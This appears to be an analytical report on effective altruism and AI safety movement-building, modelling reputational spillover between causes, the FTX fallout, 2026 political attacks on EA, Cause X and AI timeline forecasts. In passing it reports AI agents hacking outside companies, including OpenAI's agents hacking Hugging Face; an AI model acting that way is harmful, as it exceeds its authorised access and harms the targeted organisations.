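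AI safety and EA groups may share fewer students than this suggests. An organiser at Carnegie Mellon reported that AI safety and EA events there attracted largely different people. Where that is true, having both groups brings in more recruits. Gledhill accepted that where an AI safety group already exists, an EA group achieves less by recruiting the same machine-learning students and should recruit elsewhere. He suggested that the EA group also spend more time on ideas and less on social events, although he worried about losing the friendships that give newcomers the confidence to act.

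CEA's pilot for university groups more than doubled its number of highly engaged members in 2025, while Kairos was quickly adding AI safety organisers. Nationally, growth in one did not prevent growth in the other, at least when both had money. At some universities, though, the AI safety group may have taken the EA group's best people, which national totals would not show.

Competition for organisers continues after graduation. Kairos grew from 3 staff to 12 in 2026 and wants 18 by the end of the year, and CEA is hiring across many teams. Both need people who can run events, choose participants and manage a budget. Bergal thinks many of the people whom large AI safety organisations are now hiring for technical or policy work would achieve more by starting or helping to lead a recruitment programme. If she is right, even AI safety has too few organisers, and it could find more among these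 hires as well as in EA groups.

### The conference trial

In February 2024, CEA held the trial conference that the 2023 working group had favoured, which focused on global catastrophic risks. People who had already chosen to work on one of these risks could expect more useful meetings per day than at a general conference, but newcomers who were still deciding would not meet anyone working on poverty or animals.

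After the trial, CEA's EA Globals covered all causes again. Total attendance at EA Globals rose from 2,294 in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025. The broader programme may have contributed, but CEA was also promoting its events more actively, so the totals are weak evidence about which format leads to more career changes.

New organisations have since taken on much of the specialised work. The capacity-building team funds the Curve, an AI conference whose founder once ran an EA group, as well as events by the research organisation FAR.AI. Kairos expected to hold six in-person workshops between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. It considers these short workshops the best way to persuade people who already know about AI safety to start working on it full-time. A workshop of 30 gives the organisers time to talk to everyone about what to do next, though a large conference can introduce people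 to hundreds of possible colleagues.

### When an established group closes

The New York organiser did not want to lose local contacts. An established group may know, for example, which professor will supervise a thesis on AI, which civil servant will meet a student and which member needs encouragement to apply for a job. The 2020 survey probably understated the value of this work outside the leading universities, because so many of its respondents had studied at them.

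Kidd's career shows what a general group in an unlikely place can contribute. From 2018 to 2021, while studying for a doctorate in physics, he helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, Australia. His interests moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then to AI. He took the first AI safety course, failed to get two other positions, joined the MATS pilot and later became one of MATS's leaders. Few people in Brisbane worked on AI safety in 2018, so a specialised group would have struggled to find members, and Kidd might not have joined it then.

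The case for keeping general groups is weaker where they have few active members or where newcomers already have a good AI safety group nearby. It is stronger in cities far from the main AI companies, because most members will not move to California and a general group can help them find other useful work. Some organisations support both general groups and field-specific projects. By 2023, EA Switzerland was using the same staff and administration to support city and university groups, AI safety camps and several projects on alternatives to meat.

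## How reputational damage spreads between causes

When several causes share one organisation, as at EA Switzerland, they also share a reputation. Someone who reads about a scandal in effective altruism may turn down a job or a meeting with any group that uses the name, whatever the group works on. Credit spreads in the same way, so a civil servant who admires EA's record on malaria may take its advice on pandemics more seriously.

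### A model with two causes

To estimate how much separate names would help, suppose that two causes each have a probability p of a scandal in any year, and that a cause loses a share d of its recruits, partners and influence when it has one. If the causes share a name, each also loses d when the other has a scandal. If they have separate names, that additional loss falls to a fraction k of d, where k is how far outsiders still link the two.

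Expected yearly loss under one name = pd + pd = 2pd

Expected yearly loss under separate names = pd + kpd = pd(1 + k)

Suppose each cause has a scandal about once a decade (p = 0.1) and loses 30 per cent of its standing each time (d = 0.3).

| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss for each cause |
|---|---|
| One name | 6% |
| Separate names, no link in outsiders' minds (k = 0) | 3% |
| Separate names, partial link (k = 0.5) | 4.5% |
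| Separate names, strong link (k = 0.8) | 5.4% |

Separate names halve the loss if outsiders see no connection between the causes. If outsiders still see most of the connection, renaming a cause reduces its loss by only 0.6 percentage points a year.

The same calculation applies to credit. If each cause also has a yearly chance q of a success that raises its standing by g, separate names improve each cause's expected standing by (1 − k)(pd − qg). They help only when the other cause's scandals are expected to lower a cause's standing by more than its successes raise it. If the yearly chance of a success is one in ten and a success raises standing by 10 per cent, separate names improve expected standing by 2 percentage points a year when k is 0, and by 0.4 points when k is 0.8.

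Some causes are also more prone to scandal than others. Suppose global health has a scandal with probability 0.02 a year and AI safety with probability 0.2. If they share a name, both lose 6.6 per cent a year. If their names are fully separate, global health loses 0.6 per cent a year and AI safety loses 6 per cent. Nearly all the benefit of separation goes to global health, although the people who have wanted a separate name are mostly in AI safety.

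### What FTX did to EA's name

The model assumes that every scandal starts inside one cause, but FTX's collapse did not. Bankman-Fried gave to several causes and was the movement's best-known supporter, so the collapse damaged the movement's shared name directly. A separately named AI safety organisation that had taken his money would have faced many of the same questions.

The 2023 working group rated the harm to EA's brand on a scale from 0 (no damage) through 5 (moderate) to 10 (catastrophic). Its eight members gave ratings between 3 and 6, with a mean of 4.5. These were insiders' judgements, made within months of the collapse. Koehler was not convinced that the public felt so badly about EA. She thought a few months of headlines and Twitter posts were a poor guide, and wanted someone to collect steadier measures, such as applications for careers advice and conferences.

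Rethink Priorities has since surveyed American adults twice. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) reports the second survey, which reached about 5,600 people between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After asking people to explain EA in their own words, the researchers concluded that only 1 to 2 per cent really knew of it. Twenty per cent had heard of Bankman-Fried, so most Americans who knew about the scandal had no opinion of EA that it could damage.

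The people who did know of EA mostly liked it:

| People who knew of EA | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, strict test of knowledge | 51% | 38% |
| 2024, looser test | 70% | 22% |
| 2025, range across both tests | 65–70% | 20–28% |

The 2024 figures come from Rethink Priorities' *Pulse 2024*. The apparent improvement on the strict test may be due to chance, because so few people passed it. In 2025 the estimate was under 1 per cent, or fewer than about 60 of the 5,600 people surveyed.

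Among those who passed the strict test in 2025, people who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from people who had not. Most people with a negative view of EA knew about FTX. This is consistent with the scandal still hurting EA more than two years later, but Elsey warned against concluding too much from it. Some of these people may have heard of EA only because of the scandal, so telling EA's current admirers about FTX would not necessarily turn them against EA.

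National averages matter less to recruiters than the views of students at leading universities. Elsey and Moss found that people who had attended such universities were more likely to know of EA than other graduates, and earlier work by Rethink Priorities suggested that awareness at elite American universities could average over 10 per cent. A scandal can do serious damage at these universities even if most of the country never connects it with the movement.

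These surveys measured attitudes to EA, not how far its troubles spread to separately named causes. Recruitment gives a rough indication of that spread. Participation in CEA's programmes fell moderately for two years, while AI safety groups at places like MIT filled up. But ChatGPT appeared in the same month that FTX failed, so AI safety may have lost some recruits to the scandal and gained many more from the news about ChatGPT. The growth of these groups is therefore not good evidence that k is low among students.

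The link to FTX can also resurface long after the company's collapse. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026) opened its criticism of EA with the hiring of Caroline Ellison by Manifund, a fundraising platform close to the movement. Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to FTX, and has a fraud conviction. Jacobin is a socialist magazine and the article is an opinion piece, but the hiring had caused an uproar before the article appeared. A small organisation's decision about its administrative staff had given critics a new reason to bring up FTX against everyone in the movement.

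### The attacks of September 2026

The next large test came from politicians who opposed the AI safety agenda. Over the summer, AI agents had hacked outside companies, and in September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. President Trump responded that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax, and his officials and allies then turned on effective altruism. Most of the statements below come from *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) and *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The last comes from a memo that Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

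| Who | What they said |
|---|---|
| The Defense Department, on X | "Americanism, not effective altruism" |
| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | Accused EA of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to pressure the military |
| Emil Michael, under secretary of defense | Called the ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian" |
| David Sacks, Trump adviser and former AI czar | Placed EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation |
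| A political adviser to Trump, in the memo | Wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic |

The officials' posts were part of a wider campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*). The memo circulated in the White House, but its author does not work there, according to Curi and Caputo. Later articles often described the memo as the White House's own.

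The memo is the clearest example of one cause's ideas hurting another. Its author accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. The complaint about foreigners is aimed at global health, the one about shrimp at animal welfare, and the one about future people at longtermism. None of these complaints bears on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but the author used all of them to discredit people who say that it is. The author also mentioned Bankman-Fried, abortion and veganism, without directly tying them to Amodei.

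The administration would have attacked AI safety advocates as "doomers" even without the EA label. It opposed AI regulation because it feared losing ground to China and, in Nolan and Forlini's account, because a slowdown could hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted. But the label also let it attack the advocates over unrelated EA causes such as shrimp welfare. Voters with no opinion about AI regulation may have one about those causes.

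EA's politics made the label even more useful. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left. Among people who had not heard of EA, 50 per cent of Republicans and 67 per cent of Democrats liked a short description of it in Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey. Support had fallen slightly since 2024, most of all among Republicans, older people and those with less education. This decline came more than a year before the attacks. An AI safety group that needs Republican allies therefore has more reason to keep its distance from EA than one that recruits computer scientists at MIT.

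Other critics object to EA for different reasons. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) objects to its closeness to AI companies. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that EA's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. A group that carries the EA label can therefore be criticized both for slowing AI down and for helping to build it.

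### Did separate names protect anyone?

Anthropic had tried harder than most to separate itself from EA. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she didn't identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the Claude models, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said that he is not a member. The memo still called the ties between EA and the company "the Anthropic knot". These ties include Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Time magazine had also found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, which Anthropic cannot undo by disowning the label.

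Anthropic is a hard case, though, because it had other quarrels with the administration. Curi and Caputo write that the White House considered the company full of liberals and "strange Californians". Such critics may have used EA as a convenient way to attack a company they already disliked.

Smaller organisations with less history are a better test. In July, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automated development of AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. Neither has EA in its name, but in October *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the student-run Stanford Review, traced both to effective altruism.

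Wang's evidence about Guidelight concerns its two leaders. Page Hedley has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at EA Global in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Wang's evidence about the other leader, Steven Adler, is weaker. Adler once worked for an institute whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist, and donated to a political committee whose money came mostly from a group that Anthropic funds. Wang links Encode AI to the movement through Encode's funders.

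These links do not establish the "premeditated effort" that the Stanford Review alleges. People with similar worries often know one another, and a 2016 conference talk is poor evidence of a plan in 2026. But k depends on whether outsiders make the connection, fairly or not. Wang made it from public records within three months of the letter, and also attached FTX's name to an organisation that had no part in the fraud.

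Critics can do the same to one person. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) replied that Coxon was a long-time "doomer" whose effective altruist network had helped to stage the departure. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about the network, Coxon's warning is less surprising than the first reports implied, but it is no more or less likely to be true.

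The value of k therefore varies with the audience. It is probably close to 1 for political opponents and investigative reporters, who will look up an organisation's staff and donors. It is probably much lower for the public, because few people know what EA is. Most students and job applicants will be in between, though anyone who searches an organisation's name may now find articles like Wang's. This is especially awkward for AI policy groups, because the people they most need to persuade include those most likely to check.

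Global health may be better protected. In the statements quoted above, no official attacked GiveWell or malaria nets by name, although the charge of favouring foreigners came close. GiveWell has always had its own name and measure of success.

### Responses and effects

Singer, whose writings helped to inspire EA, used global health to defend the whole movement. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026), he pointed to $1.4 billion that donors had given through evaluators such as GiveWell, enough to save an expected 340,000 lives. The policy writer Abi Olvera cited the same number of lives in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) and added that EA had been the first big funder of the American campaign to build more housing. Both are examples of the credit in the model, because people are defending AI safety with achievements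 from other causes.

Olvera's complaint also shows how the exchange harms those causes, since people who work on malaria or housing under the EA name now have to answer for predictions about AI that they never made. Olvera argued that the public now judges EA by its loudest minority, the people who say that AI will kill everyone, and that much of the movement was keeping quiet. She wrote that many members do not share this view, even among those who work on AI safety.

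eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that CEA's Robinson told AFP people were curious about EA and that this was a chance to explain it better. He said AI safety got the most emphasis of any cause at the moment, but that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since global health had received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". A movement without a spokesperson is harder to discredit through one person, as EA was through Bankman-Fried, but it is slow to answer attacks.

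So far the attacks have had little visible effect on policy. Concern about AI safety was already bipartisan when they began. Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte each introduced a bill on advanced AI. Nolan and Forlini report that anti-AI sentiment seemed to grow after the administration's campaign began, and cite a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The campaign was only days old by then, and the hacking incidents more likely explain the public's alarm. Still, the administration clearly had not discredited the worry by tying it to EA.

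There is less evidence on money and recruitment. Curi and Caputo thought the attacks could worry investors as Anthropic prepared for a share offering that was expected to set a record. Robinson said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at EA Global in New York in mid-October. The conference took place about a month after the Defense Department's post, so many attendees had probably decided to come before the post appeared. CEA also has a reason to sound confident. Singer cites reporting by The Economist that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it, which would match the surveys from 2024 and 2025. None of these figures would include civil servants who quietly decline meetings or students who leave a fellowship off their CVs.

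### Arguments about the label

Karnofsky had seen the danger by 2023. He thought the label grouped global health, work on catastrophic risks and longtermism in a way that made sense to him but confused many other people. He also thought it put them under a "wrapper" that looked self-righteous and "punchable".

Bowerman, of 80,000 Hours, put more weight on how the causes sound when people present them together, because a movement that ranks causes seems to tell everyone else that their cause matters less. If one group said it was just trying to make powerful AI go well, and another said it was working on pandemics, more people could avoid the arguments about longtermism and priorities that annoy them. He also noted that problems in one area would spread less easily to others if the groups were separate. The memo used the ranking of causes ("shrimp over families") to attack people who work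 on AI, which is roughly what Bowerman had feared.

Koehler replied that the same feature attracts people. She thought the urge to find the best ways of doing good was among EA's most appealing qualities, and that people who wrote favourably about EA often seemed fascinated by it. Ranking causes is confrontational, but it also makes the movement more interesting and more open about what it believes. She suspected that some people had simply become less willing to be criticised after FTX.

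One of AFP's interviews supports both sides. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending EA Global in New York, had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major EA cause, but he later decided that he had been wrong and that the work was valuable. The mixture of causes exposed him to an argument that he might never have heard at a conference on global health.

The 2025 survey also gives Koehler some support. Its description of EA mentioned poverty, factory farming and AI together, and among people who had not heard of the movement, 57 per cent liked it and only 7 per cent disliked it. Such different causes don't seem to repel people when someone introduces them politely. The survey is little evidence of how people react when an opponent introduces them, and mildly liking the idea isn't enough to make someone join the movement.

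Karnofsky's more serious worry was that building EA might be dangerous because it attracts or strengthens people like Bankman-Fried. If he is right, separate fields would lower p as well as k in the model. Koehler doubted this. She granted that a movement devoted to "the good" in general may appeal to people who think any means are justified, but guessed that the main attraction was large stakes and ambitions. In that case, a field devoted to saving the world from a pandemic would attract similar people. She called her reply speculative, and a single case like FTX cannot settle the question.

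MacAskill went further than Koehler. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), he argued that EA's leaders had fallen into a "PR mentality" after FTX, judging what to say by its effect on EA's brand rather than by whether it was true, important and underappreciated. He objected that this had not even helped the brand, since two years of talk about it had produced little except a decline in online discussion and a growing belief that EA was a "legacy movement". He also considered it corrosive, because people who stop concentrating on what is true will end up working on the wrong things. He thought that getting the focus slightly wrong could lose nine-tenths of the good they might have done.

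He also thought EA would be controversial whatever it did. By 2025 it had angered the left through its association with billionaires, the right through its support for SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, and the technology industry through the brief firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Further controversy would therefore do less damage, and effective altruists could say what they believed. He offered Peter Singer as a model.

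The events of 2026 fit the last part of his argument well. The working group had advised against big media campaigns in 2023, but a low profile did not keep EA out of the Defense Department's posts. His claim that brand management has failed is harder to judge. The surveys found no reliable change between 2024 and 2025 among people who knew of EA, as one would expect if the effort had done nothing. But the effort was small because CEA struggled to hire communications staff, and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

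MacAskill's reasoning also applies better to EA than to the fields around it. A movement that Republican officials already dislike may not fall further in their opinion when one of its members defends the interests of shrimp. But a biosecurity group that needs those officials' votes could lose them if the officials link it to EA. Frank speech by the general movement therefore does the least damage when the fields have their own names, staff and funders, so that they don't suffer for it.

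### When a separate name looks like concealment

Organisers who choose separate names to escape EA's reputation risk looking dishonest. If the same people and donors are behind the new name, critics can call it a front, and recruits may feel deceived.

Effective altruists have worried about a similar problem inside their movement. Most of the 2023 working group thought that much EA outreach understated the movement's concern with existential risk, rating their agreement between 6 and 8 out of 10. Separate AI safety groups solve this problem, because students who join one can see what its organisers care about. But they can create the opposite problem if the organisers hide that the group came out of EA.

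In the model, with k at 0.8, a separate name saves each cause 0.6 per cent of its standing a year. If the cause keeps its ties to EA secret, and this creates even a 2 per cent yearly chance of an exposure that would reduce its standing by 30 per cent, the expected loss is also 0.6 per cent, which cancels the saving. With k at 0, the yearly chance of exposure would have to reach 10 per cent to cancel the saving. But secrecy is worst for groups whose ties are easy to discover, which are also the most tempted to try it, because they have both a high k and a high chance of exposure.

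A course can leave out EA ideas without hiding its ties to EA. The leaders polled in August 2023 mostly wanted AI safety outreach to do without EA ideas, and a teacher can explain how AI systems fail without mentioning malaria or moral philosophy. A student is more likely to feel deceived if she asks who pays for the course and gets an evasive answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's website names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, and Encode AI lists its supporters. These disclosures made Wang's investigation easier, but they also weaken the charge of secrecy. The story would have been far more damaging if Wang had found an undisclosed grant.

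Suppose Nadia takes a course from BlueDot Impact and two years later reads that its funder also pays for EA groups. She would already know this if BlueDot had told her when she enrolled. Otherwise, she may wonder what else her teachers left out, and she may also begin to doubt what they taught her about AI.

A field can lower k more reliably by actually becoming more independent, with researchers, board members and donors who have no history in EA. The leaders polled in 2023 already wanted AI safety to include many more such people. Money from Anthropic's founders would help little, because the memo's author has already linked them to the movement.

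## Changing priorities when the evidence or the time available changes

AI safety becomes harder to discredit as people with no history in EA join it. But those people have chosen one problem, and they may see little reason to leave it if another turns out to matter more.

### Why a general movement can change course

Koehler considered this a disadvantage of moving resources into separate fields. Members of a general movement often try to stay "up for grabs", so they can still be persuaded to join the field with the best case. She thought this was why more of the community had moved into work on existential risk over time. People in separate fields mostly stay where they start, so the funders who build those fields have to divide people well at the beginning.

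Suppose funders recruit 500 people into biosecurity and 500 into AI safety, and then learn that a person in AI safety does twice as much good. If each biosecurity worker does one unit of good, putting everyone into AI safety would have produced 2,000 units. If half the biosecurity workers now move to AI safety, the total is 1,750. If only a tenth move, it is 1,550.

Koehler also thought EA made it easier to change fields. Many people wrongly believe that they must have spent their whole career in a field to contribute to it, and this belief weakens when AI researchers and biosecurity specialists know one another. These contacts also draw attention to questions that fall between fields, such as how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. People in EA also take an interest in strange new problems before any organisations are dedicated to them. Koehler warned that even a funder who supported several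 fields would be investing less in the movement that had created new fields.

Koehler accepted that these benefits shrink as people become justifiably more confident about which problems matter most. Someone who is nearly certain that AI is the most pressing problem gains little from a community that keeps asking which problem is. She called acting on such confidence a bet that could still be worth making. She thought a shortage of time was another strong reason to specialise, but only in AI and the parts of other fields that relate to it. A shortage of time gives no reason to build a separate field for animal welfare, for example.

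A researcher whose team covers several causes said that an organisation devoted to one problem rarely announces that the problem has become less important, because its income depends on donors believing that it is as important as ever. General organisations also have donors with favourite causes, but they can survive changing how they rank causes.

Koehler's argument is about people, though, and money can move much faster. A foundation can redirect its grants within a year and send new recruits to a different field without asking anyone to leave the old one. When a field grows by half every year, more than half of its members joined in the last two years, so funders can quickly change the balance between fields just by recruiting elsewhere. Training programmes can also branch out, as MATS and SPAR did when they added biosecurity to AI safety. This works when there is time to train newcomers.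 In an emergency, only people who already have experience can help at once, so they do have to switch.

### The chance of a better cause

Effective altruists use "Cause X" to mean a hypothetical cause that almost everyone ignores but that deserves a large share of the movement's resources. A simple model shows how likely such a cause must be to justify recruiting generalists. At the start, everyone works on the best cause known today, where each person's work is worth 1.

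| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a better cause appears | 0.1 |
| k | Value of work on the better cause, compared with the old one | 5 |
| g | Share of the general movement that would move to it | 0.5 |
| s | Share of the specialist field that would move to it | 0.1 |
| m | People the specialist route recruits for each one the general route recruits | Unknown |

Each person who moves adds k − 1 to the value of their work, so the two routes are worth:

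General route = 1 + qg(k − 1)

Specialist route = m[1 + qs(k − 1)]

With the example values, the general route is worth 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2. The specialist route is worth 1.04m, so it is better if m is more than about 1.15. An organiser should therefore advertise AI safety alone if doing so would recruit at least about 15 per cent more people, even though few of them would ever leave for a better cause.

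The only available estimates of q come from the leaders polled in August 2023. The organisers asked how likely it was that some cause deserved over a fifth of the EA community's resources but was getting little attention. The 31 people who answered gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 26 per cent, so a few must have thought it quite likely. At 26 per cent, the specialist route needs m to exceed about 1.38.

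The mean is the better figure for someone who trusts all the respondents equally, because the value of each route rises in proportion to q. But several leaders criticised the question, which set no time frame and left "little attention" vague, and three declined to answer it because of its definitions. The answer also depends on how broadly one defines a cause, since AI welfare could be a new cause or a neglected part of AI safety. Some respondents thought that the best neglected opportunities might be scattered projects rather than a single cause. Others doubted that EA had overlooked anything so large after years of searching, or expected the discovery to come after AI had changed the world.

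The model's q should also be lower than the probability these leaders gave, because a cause may exist without anyone finding it or making a convincing case for it in time. And if a cause deserves a fifth of the community's resources, half the community should not move to it. If only 20 per cent of generalists and 4 per cent of specialists moved, the specialist route would be better above 1.06 with the median estimate and above 1.16 with the mean.

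Other assumptions favour the general route. The table shows how the result changes when q is 0.26.

| Change to the example | Specialist route wins if m exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.38 |
| The better cause is 20 times as valuable | 2.32 |
| 30% of specialists would move | 1.16 |

The threshold cannot exceed g divided by s, which is 5 in the example, however valuable the new cause is. AI safety's fivefold lead in applicants at MIT could easily shrink to an m of about 1.3 by the time recruits are doing the work, a value between the thresholds for the median and mean estimates. The model therefore doesn't settle the question, but in it a small chance of a better cause cannot outweigh a large recruitment advantage.

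The leaders' suggestions for Cause X help estimate how many specialists would move. Three named digital sentience, two named whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and two named how to govern a world that already has AGI. Others suggested wild animals, invertebrates, war and economic growth. An AI safety researcher could take up most of the popular suggestions more easily than someone who had spent five years on malaria. So s may be well above a tenth if the next important problem comes out of AI, but close to zero if it concerns insects.

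### How many people switch

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 42 per cent of 1,944 respondents now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined EA. Those who had changed had been in EA for 3.6 years on average, slightly longer than those who had not. People who described themselves as highly engaged were more likely to have changed.

This is close to the 50 per cent in the example, but it measures opinions, and someone can decide that AI matters more than poverty without changing jobs, perhaps because her doctorate is in development economics or she has a mortgage to pay. The survey also left out people who had quit EA, some of whom may have left because they did not want to change cause.

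When they had to choose a single broad cause, just over half of the respondents who had changed cause chose the long-term future. Of those who described their earlier priority, 57 per cent had started with global poverty and 11 per cent with climate change. Among all the respondents who chose the long-term future, 55 per cent had changed cause since joining, compared with 16 per cent of those who chose global poverty. These changes mostly followed the direction that EA's leading organisations recommended, so they don't show whether respondents would leave AI for something less fashionable, which matters more for Cause X.

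Comparing each year's average ratings would be even less reliable. In its 2020 survey, Rethink Priorities warned that such averages can shift because people with one view leave and people with another join, even if nobody changes their mind. *Have EA priorities changed over time* avoids this problem by following people who answered both the 2015 and the 2017 surveys. Among them, AI had the largest net gain, and about 14 per cent changed their view of how much priority poverty deserved. That is a much slower rate of change over two years than the 2019 figure might suggest.

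Many members also joined because of a particular cause. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, almost a third of respondents thought they probably would not have become involved if EA had not worked on the causes that interested them most at the time, while 57 per cent thought they probably would have. The first group may have changed their minds after joining, but they were less cause-neutral when they arrived than the movement's principles would suggest. After more than a decade of argument, members still disagree about causes. Respondents to the *EA Survey 2024* would on average give 37 per cent of resources to people in the near term, 35 per cent to longtermist causes and 24 per cent to animals. The leaders polled a year earlier would have given about two-thirds to existential risk alone. Either some members who are supposedly open to persuasion have not been persuaded to support the strongest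 cause, or members have sincerely weighed the arguments and disagree about which cause is strongest.

None of these surveys covered specialists from outside EA, so s remains a guess. It probably depends on age as much as on ideology. A student who has taken one AI safety course can move to biosecurity almost as easily as a student in an EA group can, but a virologist with a laboratory cannot easily move to AI, even if she believes in cause neutrality.

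This suggests keeping the general movement for people who have not yet chosen a field. *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* describes an arrangement in which each field would have its own equivalent of CEA, while EA would concentrate on research that compares causes and on work that serves several fields. EA conferences would mainly be for undecided people, others who could help them decide, a few important people from each field, and people starting new fields. Those who had already chosen a field would go to more specialised events.

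A new field can use only a few people at first, which makes a small general movement more attractive. If a new problem can absorb 100 people in its early years and half of generalists are willing to move to it, 200 generalists are enough. Another 2,000 would add little, except for any extra chance that one of them notices the problem.

### How many years remain

Ord's case for early movement-building assumed that decades remained. Suppose that someone who joins through a general group needs five years to become useful, because she first has to choose a cause and then learn it, while a specialist recruit needs two years. If the work has to happen within T years, the general recruit contributes T − 5 years of work and the specialist T − 2, with negative values counted as zero.

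Multiplying each route's value by these years gives new thresholds for m. The last two columns use the example values for everything except q.

| Years left | Useful years, general | Useful years, specialist | Specialist route wins if m exceeds (q = 0.1) | Specialist route wins if m exceeds (q = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 10 | 13 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
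| 30 | 25 | 28 | 1.03 | 1.23 |

With four years left, the specialist route is better however few people it recruits, because general recruits arrive too late to contribute. With fifteen years left, it is better at the lower value of q even if it recruits slightly fewer people than the general route. The three-year delay becomes unimportant only over several decades.

The calculation favours the general route by assuming that a better cause appears early enough for people to spend all their useful years on it. It favours building specific fields by leaving out the growth that Ord expected when recruits bring in more recruits, and by keeping q the same for every horizon, although a better cause is more likely to appear over thirty years than over four. The training times are also guesses. MacAskill estimated that a typical member of a university group is 20 and needs about three years to start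 contributing meaningfully to AI safety.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, thinks there is very little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean a system that an AI company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

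The AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI to take much longer. For the panel, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

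Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying their probabilities by the 80 per cent chance that it does gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The calculation is inexact because the figures are medians of different answers.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
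| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |

Differences in definition explain little of the gap between the two forecasts. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could outperform top experts more than twenty years before the panel's median date for outperforming nine in ten professionals, even though outperforming top experts is harder. The panel's requirements for cost, commercial release and agreement among its members could add a few years to its date, but not twenty.

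Newer evidence explains some of the difference. The AI Futures Project based its revision mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The panel answered months before that estimate, but its short-term predictions looked too slow even then. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

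But the AI Futures Project has also had to correct itself repeatedly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Three months later, they found that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration they now believed was happening. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows other forecasters moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026.

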